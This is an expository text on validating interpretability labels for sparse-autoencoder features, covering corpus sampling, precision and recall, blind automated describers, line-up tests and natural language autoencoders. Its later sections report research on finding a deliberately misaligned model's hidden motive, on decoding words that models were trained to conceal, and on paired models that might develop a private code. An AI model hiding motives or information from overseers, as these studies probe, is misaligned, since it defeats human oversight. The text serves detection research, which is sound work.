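Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their work may avoid the BERT illusion. They used one large mixed corpus, which looks like a simple solution, and they chose neurons that help predict one particular word, which should behave more consistently. For each neuron, they took the top 20 of 10,000 prompts from the Pile and counted how many of the Pile's component datasets those prompts came from. None of the 50 sets they counted came from a single component, and 37 came from three to five. Anyone who uses a mixed corpus can report this count.

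Ranking passages from a mixed corpus can still miss a feature's second meaning. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped for only 38% of corpus pairs. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled top ten would have left out one of the two patterns. It is safer to rank passages separately within each corpus, have someone describe each list and then compare the descriptions.

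Three or four corpora of clearly different kinds, such as web pages, fiction, code and conversation, are a reasonable minimum. One of them should resemble the text where people will use the label. If a developer wants to monitor an assistant's transcripts, for example, results from Wikipedia are of limited use. The same applies to directions that researchers derive from specially written stories, such as emotion vectors. Drawing more than one sample from each corpus also helps. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the features with the best-scoring descriptions differed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, so a difference between two corpora may be partly sampling noise.

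A natural corpus is also a selection, though someone else made it for other purposes. The Quora corpus consists of questions, and novels often describe people reaching into pockets. Precision depends heavily on how common the concept is in the chosen corpus. Suppose the doubt feature has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision is about 90% in a corpus where 1 passage in 10 expresses doubt, but only about 7% where 1 in 1,000 does. A precision figure therefore means little without the name of the corpus and the concept's frequency in it. The researcher should also choose her corpora before she sees the results, because trying several and reporting the best one would bias the results in the same way as hand-picking prompts.

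As with prompts, a feature is more likely to be active somewhere in a long passage, which makes it look less exclusive, but a short passage can leave out context the feature needs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut passages to ten tokens on either side of the active token, and many features were then no longer active on their own examples. They excluded these features and any with fewer than 15 examples, which removed 79% of the features in their widest SAEs. A good compromise is to give the model a long passage but label and score only a short piece of it.

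### Labelling across the whole range

Most features are active weakly far more often than strongly, so the top passages are an unusual sample. Suppose the doubt feature is active on 10,000 of a million passages, and the researcher labels 50 passages at each level:

| Activation | Passages in the corpus | Share of the 50 that express doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 100% |
| Medium | 900 | 80% |
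| Weak | 9,000 | 20% |

Weighting each level's precision by its number of passages gives the correct estimate, (100 + 720 + 1,800) / 10,000, or 26%. A plain average of the three levels gives 67%, and the top passages alone give 100%. She could also report precision separately for each level, or count the feature as active only above some threshold. She should choose the threshold before the final test.

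The specificity ratings by Templeton and colleagues were an early version of this. Anthropic's previous work had measured exclusivity only for features with an exact test, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Templeton and colleagues had Claude rate passages, which made it possible to measure features for abstract concepts too. Passages matched the concept well when the feature was strongly active and less well when it was weakly active. For instance, the transit infrastructure feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

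Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation might represent low confidence or a related idea, or might come from an imperfect SAE or a slightly wrong label. They are not too concerned, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair point about behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm, because weak activations could cause most of the alarms unless she sets a high threshold.

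A common shortcut is to test a label on a sample drawn half from the top activations and half from random passages. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this makes overly broad labels hard to detect. When they doubled the number of passages carrying a label by adding wrong ones at random, the correlation between label and activation fell noticeably for over 99% of neurons under uniform sampling, but for only 60% under the shortcut. They give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. If raters see only its top images, "animal" fits as well as "pet", because they don't see the animals that leave the neuron at zero, such as a bear.

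Uniform sampling is inefficient because most passages are uninformative. In *importance sampling*, the researcher picks informative passages more often and gives each a correspondingly smaller weight. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies this method to neurons in image models and reports that it cuts the cost of human ratings about 30-fold. The same method applies to text features, though the saving may differ.

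Whoever labels the passages should see only the text and the concept. A labeller who can see that the feature was active on "perhaps" will be tempted to find doubt in the sentence, and one who sees an activation of zero may overlook doubt that is there. Passages where the feature is active should therefore be mixed in random order with passages where it is inactive. A second labeller should label some of the same passages to measure how often the two agree.

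Measuring recall requires labeling silent passages, and the researcher needs to label many of them when the concept is rare. In the example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the 990,000 silent passages expresses doubt. The feature then misses 990 cases and has a recall of 73%. But if the researcher labels only 50 silent passages, there is about a 95% chance that she will find none of those cases, and she may conclude that the feature misses nothing. She needs to label several thousand, which in practice means using a language model.

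The labeller's mistakes then matter. If the labeller wrongly finds a concept in just 1% of passages without it, and the concept appears in 1 passage in 1,000, about 10 in every 11 passages it selects will be mistakes, so even a perfect feature will seem to miss most of them. The main protections are a strict threshold for the labeller's ratings and human checks of the passages it selects.

Searching for keywords is faster, but it makes recall look better than it is. A search for "might" or "perhaps" finds only the expressions of uncertainty that the researcher already expected, and a feature that responds only to those words would have perfect recall on them. A researcher who has to search should use several unrelated methods and also label a random sample of the passages that all of them rejected. She can also use a specialised corpus in which the concept is common, such as travel writing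 for the Golden Gate Bridge, and report those results separately.

### When the feature stays silent

In July 2024, two months after the specificity ratings, Anthropic's researchers used their Transformer Circuits Thread to publish a measurement of recall. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 natural snippets of 128 tokens, from 0 to 10, for relevance to the concept behind each of the four features that Templeton and colleagues had presented in detail. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the relevant snippets. Even 160,000 snippets contained too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse.

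The other three features did not activate on most of the relevant snippets, including some that Claude rated highly relevant and people confirmed. The brain sciences feature did not activate on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, which Claude had rated 10. The transit feature did not activate on a discussion of how to bore tunnels. These features had looked excellent when Anthropic measured only how well the passages that activated them matched the label.

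One likely reason is that the labels were too broad. The top examples for the brain sciences feature mostly showed people discussing books and courses about the brain, so "popular discussion of neuroscience" might have been a better label. The researchers also found other features active on some of the missed tokens, including one that responded near the word "brain". They suggest that several features may together represent a broad topic. Some features had higher recall than the ones Anthropic had highlighted, but they tended to be less specific to the topic. The one with the highest recall for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they involved the brain.

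Tian and colleagues avoid the problem of broad labels by not using a label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature was active and asked for ten new texts like them. They then measured the feature's sensitivity, which they define as the share of the new texts on which it was active. They left out automatic descriptions of the feature after early trials in which including them made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

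Most features did well by this measure, with averages between 0.85 and 0.94 in a family of SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B. This is compatible with Anthropic's much worse result, because a feature can respond reliably to text like its own examples and still miss most of what its label covers.

However, of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe these as "many" interpretable features, although they are only 6% of the total. To check that the generated texts were not at fault, they asked people to compare single texts with a feature's real examples, without saying where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. So the low scores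 seem to reflect features failing to activate on relevant text. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" does not activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates instead.

The method has limits here. A language model wrote the new texts, so they are not a natural corpus, and they can vary only in ways the 15 examples suggest. The results also cover the simpler and more common features, because the researchers had to exclude many others.

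Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases to study a similar decline in TopK SAEs, which set all but the k highest-scoring features to zero. As width and k increased together, the sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95. Varying width alone made little difference, but raising k alone from 32 to 128 lowered the rarer features' sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497.

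That conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider and rises when more features are active at once. The two studies used different models, SAEs and kinds of text, so it isn't clear which result is more general. Huang and colleagues also found that features that had only just made it into the top k disappeared after paraphrasing 94% of the time, while those furthest above the cutoff disappeared 0.6% of the time. So before deciding that a feature doesn't cover a passage, a researcher should check the feature's score before the cutoff is applied, in case it narrowly missed being active.

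## Getting a description from a model that does not know the hypothesis

Once the researcher has collected passages that activate the doubt feature, she needs a description of what they have in common. If she writes it herself, she will probably see doubt because she is looking for it. She can instead get a blind description by giving the passages to a language model without telling it anything about her hypothesis or her hand-picked prompts. Her expectations can still distort how she compares that description with her hypothesis.

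### The automated procedure

Researchers already describe most SAE features automatically. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has automatic descriptions for 129,642 of the 131,072 features in one dictionary, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). The usual steps are:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a corpus and record the feature's activation at every token.
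2. Choose some passages on which the feature is active, and set other text aside for testing.
3. Mark the active tokens in each chosen passage.
4. Give the marked passages to a second language model, the describer, and ask what they have in common.
5. Save the answer unchanged and test it on the text set aside.

For the sentence in the first section, the describer would be given "I **think** the train **might be** late", perhaps with the activations 2.1, 4.6 and 0.8 underneath. Without the marks, it could just as easily describe the feature as representing trains or lateness.

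Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and had GPT-4 describe each neuron from the 20 texts that most activated it, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 reached 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates in even the most confident descriptions when it treated each one as a claim about exactly which text activates the neuron.

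Polysemantic neurons were part of the problem, because no short description could fit them. SAE features were easier to describe, but there were far more of them. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released an open pipeline and estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features with it would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe that pipeline in full in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of mostly web text. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to the describer, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it for a short description of the pattern and told it not to list several possible interpretations. About 15% of the features in one large dictionary were never active in the sample, so the pipeline could not describe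 them. That figure fell to 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

The description depends heavily on which passages the model is shown. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which suggests the feature responds to a string of letters at least as much as to a concept. When another model used the descriptions to recognise passages that activate the feature, it was right 74% of the time with the narrower description and 93% with the broader one, compared with 50% for guessing.

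For another feature, the strongest passages worked better. They produced a clear description about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles, with 54%. Descriptions from wider samples scored better on average, but it is worth keeping two descriptions, one from the top passages and one from the whole range.

Recent work mixes top passages with passages from across the activation range and separates description from testing more strictly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describer up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test passages come from different articles. Two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each write descriptions and test the other's.

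### What a blind describer protects against

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this kind of interpretation "bottom-up" and call starting from a concept "top-down". If a researcher finds a feature top-down and then gets a bottom-up description of it, she has two accounts with different weaknesses.

The describer protects against confirmation bias because the hypothesis can't bias it toward "doubt" over "weather forecasts", and it did not choose the passages. If its description is still "expressions of uncertainty", the agreement is much less likely to come from the researcher's expectations.

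However, a model asked for a pattern will usually give one, much as the annotators in the BERT study found patterns in the top sentences for random directions. It is sensible to let the model answer "no clear pattern" and to include some random directions among the features it describes.

Using several describers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat three describers as independent coders, like researchers who separately categorise the same interviews, and take agreement as a sign of reliability. They acknowledge that the describers may agree because they share a bias. This is a serious possibility because language models learn from much of the same text. For example, all three might mention a passage's topic and overlook that every marked word ends in "-ly". Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore also test the descriptions and have people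 inspect some of the features.

A human who doesn't know the hypothesis can also write the description. Paulo and colleagues found that human descriptions scored about as well as those by Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In EleutherAI's earlier comparison, the human was one team member who described 35 features, so this is weak evidence about people in general. For a single important feature, it is probably worth asking both a person and a model.

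### How the hypothesis gets back in

A prompt that names the hypothesis is the most obvious way to reveal it to the model. "Do these passages express doubt?" encourages a yes, so a neutral question such as "What do the marked words have in common?" is better. Less obviously, the researcher can reveal the hypothesis by using an AI assistant that already has her notes in its context. The model writing the description should start with an empty context and receive only the passages and a fixed prompt.

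A prompt can also restrict the answer without naming the hypothesis. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked their describer for a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and told it not to look for a trigger word. This suited their goal of describing whole passages. But if the doubt feature really responds to the word "might", a describer with those instructions would probably miss it and write something closer to "doubt". The examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. If every sample answer names an emotion, the describer will probably name one too.

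The choice of passages may also introduce the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher who thinks a feature represents uncertainty saves time by keeping only passages with "might", "perhaps" or "unsure". Nearly all of them express some uncertainty, so the describer may well write "uncertainty" for any feature that is active in them, even one that represents weather. The same bias arises if she sees which passages don't fit her hypothesis and then removes them as noise.

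Repeated attempts bring back the multiple testing problem. She might change the number of passages, then the prompt, then the describer, and stop when a description mentions doubt. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of producing an apparent match by luck, five attempts would produce at least one match 41% of the time. She should fix the number of runs in advance and report every description.

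Finally, the researcher may be too generous when she compares the description with her hypothesis. If she thinks the feature represents doubt, she could persuade herself that "tentative language", "speculation about the future" or "informal opinion" confirms this, because all three are related to doubt.

### Who should be blind, and to what

Three roles need protection, and hiding the hypothesis from one does little for the others:

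| Role | What to hide | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the passages | The hypothesis | The passages favour the expected label |
| Describing the feature | The hypothesis, the hand-picked prompts and any existing label | The description repeats the hypothesis |
| Judging the match | Which candidate is the researcher's, and how strongly the feature responded | A loose resemblance counts as a match |

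The easiest way to blind the choice of passages is to have a program make it. For example, the researcher could specify 20 top-activating passages and 20 random ones where the feature is active from each corpus before she looks at any of them. She still chooses the corpora, so a biased choice there can still bias the passages.

Published studies tend to blind only some of these roles. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a model classified features in three runs, each with a fresh context. It saw each feature's top 20 vocabulary entries but not the researchers' labels or claims about the feature, so it could not simply agree with them. Because the three runs used the same model, prompt and item order, agreement between them shows that the classifications are repeatable but is weaker evidence that they are right.

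In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible for 92.5% of the features. But both saw the proposed interpretation, and it is much easier to find a given interpretation plausible than to come up with it unprompted.

Wang and colleagues blinded their judge more thoroughly. They wanted to know whether an SAE trained on the average activation over a passage learns more high-level concepts than one trained on single tokens. They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, they showed the judge, a language model, ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different held-out document. The judge did not know which SAE the feature came from, what its number was or how strongly it activated.

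A feature passed if at least six of the ten passages shared a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation, could explain the pattern. The pass rate was 34.8% for the passage-level SAE and 17.2% for the standard one. With 1,000 features per SAE, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. The judge couldn't tell the SAEs apart, so could not have deliberately favoured one.

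Blinding doesn't explain the gap, however. Averaging over a passage emphasises its topic, so even a random direction in the averaged activations might select passages about similar things. Running the same test on random directions would show how much of the 34.8% comes from averaging alone. The judge also saw no passages on which the feature was inactive, so a pass doesn't show that the feature is active only on the described topic.

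### Choosing from a line-up

To check fairly whether the blind description matches her hypothesis, the researcher can give a judge the description and ten candidate hypotheses, including hers, and ask which fits best. The judge may be a person or another model, and doesn't know which candidate is hers. If the description is unrelated to all ten and the judge has no favourite, the chance of picking hers is 10%.

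This is better than asking whether two descriptions agree, because a yes-or-no answer has no obvious chance level. Meng and colleagues asked a model whether their own descriptions, which they derive from a feature's direction, agreed with the ones on Neuronpedia. On one set of 1,000 features, the model judged that their best system's descriptions agreed 56.1% of the time. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often the model would also accept a description of a different feature. They note that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because the Neuronpedia descriptions are themselves inferences from examples.

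A line-up is informative only if its wrong answers are plausible. If the other nine candidates are labels like "French recipes" and "football scores", the judge will pick "doubt" for any description related to speech or thought. The alternatives should include labels of similar features, meaning those that are active on many of the same passages or have similar directions. They should also include any rival explanations the researcher knows about, such as "the word *might*". All ten candidates should be similar in length and style and appear in random order.

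The judge may still favour one candidate regardless of the description. For example, it might choose "the writer is uncertain" over "sentences with a comma" because the first sounds more like a discovery. The researcher can check for this by giving the judge descriptions of unrelated features with the same ten candidates. If it picks "the writer is uncertain" for 30% of them, then 30% is the real chance level for that candidate. She should also let the judge answer "none of these", so that it doesn't have to choose the least bad candidate.

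Even a clear match on one feature is modest evidence, since it would happen by luck one time in ten. Asking the same judge again with the candidates in a new order shows whether the choice is stable, but doesn't make it any less likely that the original description matched by luck. The test is much stronger with several hypotheses about different features, because three or more matches in five separate line-ups would happen by luck less than 1% of the time.

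### When one description fits many features

A vague description can pass a line-up without being very informative. Suppose the describer writes "words that modify a statement". That fits doubt, negation, emphasis and conditions equally well, so a judge choosing among those four would pick "doubt" 25% of the time, even if the feature were really about negation. A match therefore gives the researcher no reason to prefer doubt to the other three.

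*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often different features share a label, using 722 features from two small models. Researchers in an earlier project had labelled these features by hand, with only 235 different labels. At least one other feature had the same label for 82.1% of the features, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns".

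McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits of information to identify the feature. The average over all 722 features was 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

A description can be accurate about when a feature is active and still fit many other features, so testing it on one feature at a time won't reveal that it is too broad. McCann proposes testing it on pairs of texts, where one text activates the feature and the other activates only a similar feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, likewise treats a description as a hypothesis that has to distinguish the intended property from its alternatives.

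The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to SAE features in general. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or the pronouns "he" and "she", so the collection seems to cover a narrow range of features, which would naturally share labels. McCann acknowledges that some features may also represent the same thing at different layers, in which case a shared label is correct. McCann expects automatic descriptions to repeat even more often but did not test this. Automatic descriptions are often a full sentence, while the human labels averaged three words, so exact repeats may be rarer even if many descriptions are equally vague.

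The human labellers added notes such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts" to some features labelled "plural nouns", which would help to tell those features apart. As a partial remedy, the describer should be free to add a qualification like these, and the researcher should keep it. In the line-up, she can ask the judge to mark every candidate that fits before choosing the best one. If the judge marks four, the describer's answer is too vague to support her own description.

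### One match and one mismatch

For the doubt feature, the ten candidates might be:

- the writer is uncertain
- predictions about the future
- the word "might" in any sense
- negation
- first-person opinions
- polite requests
- questions
- conditions with "if"
- reports of what other people said
- permission

A program draws 40 active passages from web pages, fiction and conversation, and a describer with an empty context writes, "Phrases showing that the writer is not sure whether something is true, such as 'perhaps', 'I think' and 'might'." The judge marks only "the writer is uncertain" as fitting and chooses it whatever order the options appear in, so the description matches the researcher's hypothesis. The hypothesis could easily have failed this test, because the judge could have chosen "predictions" or "the word *might*" instead.

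Suppose the describer had written "Statements about what will happen, especially the weather." The judge would choose "predictions about the future", and the researcher should record a mismatch, even though she could argue that the description is close enough because forecasts are often uncertain.

A mismatch between the description and the hypothesis doesn't prove the hypothesis wrong. The program may have drawn too many passages from one weather site, or the describer may have detected the topic but missed the uncertainty. The researcher can check which sites the passages came from, and she can run a second describer on new passages if she planned that from the start. She should not drop the weather passages just because they don't fit her hypothesis.

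The most useful next step is to find text that fits one label but not the other. "It will rain at noon" is a prediction that expresses no doubt, and "perhaps the shop had already closed" expresses doubt about the past. If the feature is active on passages like the first and inactive on passages like the second, "predictions" is the better label. If it is active on both, neither label is adequate, and any replacement needs a new line-up and new passages.

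## Descriptions read from the activation itself

The describer in the previous section works from a list of passages, so its answer depends on which passages a program selects. Researchers can also train a language model to turn the activation vector, the list of numbers at a single token, directly into text, without a list of passages. The text could be a useful second check on a feature's label, but much of it may be false even when this model does very well at the task it was trained on.

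### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented such a method at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives an activation vector in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
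- The **reconstructor** reads only that description and tries to rebuild the vector.

If h is the original vector and R(z) is the vector rebuilt from description z, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to make this error small. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn a higher reward. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

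FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

Suppose the vectors have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt vectors have an average error of 0.15. The FVE is then 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such a vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Claude snippets of text and asked which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. This "warm start" typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style helped keep the text readable.

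The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, so most of it came from the warm start.

For the doubt feature, the researcher could decode the vector at "might" in "I think the train might be late". The verbalizer doesn't receive the sentence, a set of passages or a concept to look for, which is an advantage over hand-picked prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of doubt is better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Does this vector represent doubt?", which a decoder could guess.

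But the researcher still chooses the layer and the tokens. In one experiment with a model that had a hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA trained near the middle layer mentioned the motive, while those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not. Claude's summaries also affect what the descriptions cover.

### How false text can earn a good score

The training objective doesn't require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description only has to identify the vector. Suppose a description reads, "Active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news." If the first half is enough to rebuild the vector, the second half could be false without lowering the score. How often this happens has to be measured.

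In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to test the effect of initialization. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other started from statements Claude wrote that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model then judged whether the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were true of the text.

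| Warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt the vectors almost equally well, although one's descriptions contained about ten times as many true claims as the other's. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when asked to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

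Training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it can keep false statements that do. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a model that read only the descriptions answered classification questions about the source with 79–86% accuracy and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

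A description can be informative and still get details wrong. In one of their examples, the source text gave a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave three invented names instead.

These percentages may overstate how badly the descriptions represent the model. A description might mention a word that the model predicts will come next, and the judge would mark it as unsupported because the word is not in the text yet. The judge was also a language model. Even so, trusting any single detail in a description would be unwise.

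Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did better, according to figures that Zhang and Turner cite. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about other details. For the doubt feature, a theme such as "tentative language" would therefore deserve more trust than a detail such as "a passenger worrying about a delayed train".

It isn't clear that further training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose in three models as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, based on the whole range of vectors that fit a description. For Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in usefulness.

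### Testing single claims

If the reconstructor could be used to distinguish true claims from false ones, a researcher could filter the descriptions with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true claims usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The pattern was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) compared each description with altered versions and with descriptions of other conversations. The original gave a better reconstruction of the activation than another conversation's description in all 320 comparisons. But it did better than a version with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations (95% interval 47–73%; chance is 50%). On average, changing one claim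 added 0.06 degrees to the reconstruction error, while light rewording that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees.

However, Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that most claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. That would move the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor were good at telling true claims from false ones. The comparison with rewording doesn't depend on this assumption, and it shows that the reconstructor is more sensitive to wording than to a change in one fact.

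*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be present, a control test detected it only 28% of the time.

The two models might also develop a private code, in which words carry information other than their ordinary meaning. A reader would then misunderstand text that works well for the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï's rewording test also showed little sign of a code.

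In Dingeto's artificial scenarios, where the true contents were known exactly, private codes appeared in all five standard training runs. The paired reconstructor relied on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored. Released NLAs don't seem to have a serious problem with this, but anyone who trains a new one should repeat the paraphrase test and try a second reconstructor.

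A description can also be true but tell the researcher nothing new, because it repeats the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some descriptions quote the context word for word. They note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness, so those tests don't show what an NLA adds beyond the text.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, directly tested whether an NLA helps predict a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would change a given behaviour. In one example, renaming a function's parameters stopped a model from misdescribing its output. Access to an NLA did not improve the predictions. Over 1,294 cases, it changed AUROC, which measures how well the predictions rank real effects above absent ones, by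 −0.012, with a confidence interval that included zero. SAE features didn't help either. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but it stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

### Validation by other methods

The inventors of NLAs acknowledge many of these problems. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the description of a rhyme about a rabbit mentions a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that nobody can tell which part of a vector led to which part of a description, and that the verbalizer may infer things the vector doesn't contain. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. NLAs take a lot of compute, since they write hundreds of tokens for every vector. The researchers recommend using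 the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing those in other ways.

In their best-known case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely any other. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

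Finding the data strongly supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that an NLA was needed to form it. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The right one was among the first three in 16 of 20 attempts. The people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have helped, but ordinary brainstorming would probably have been a good start.

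Other checks changed the model's activations. At the end of a line of verse, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The result shows that the rebuilt vectors can affect behaviour but, as Šekrst and Geld note about such experiments, it doesn't establish that the original description was right about the activation's role.

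NLAs did better in an auditing game, in which an automated investigator tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this differs from their own result because a planted motive shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something already in it.

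### From one vector to a recurring feature

An NLA describes everything it can recover from one vector at one token, which may include the topic, the grammar and the likely next word. A feature is only one contributor to that vector, and it recurs in many contexts. If the NLA's description of the vector at "might" mentions doubt, the doubt feature may be responsible, but so may any other feature active at that token.

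A researcher could instead give the verbalizer the feature's own direction. Lin and Chanin (2026) tried this with SAE features from Gemma-3-27B in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog. Some of the labels matched the top-activating texts or the existing automatic labels. Lin and Chanin gave no success rate, called the exercise "super unscientific" and said they had no idea why it sometimes worked. They also compared the feature's direction with a vector rebuilt from its label, and the match was almost always very poor.

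The verbalizer was trained on complete vectors, and a single feature's direction is a different kind of input. It may still work on some unfamiliar inputs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word and decoded the difference between their vectors and those of the original models. The decoded text revealed the word for most of the models. This is encouraging, but a secret word is much easier to check than a label such as "doubt". Researchers using this method should also run the random-direction control.

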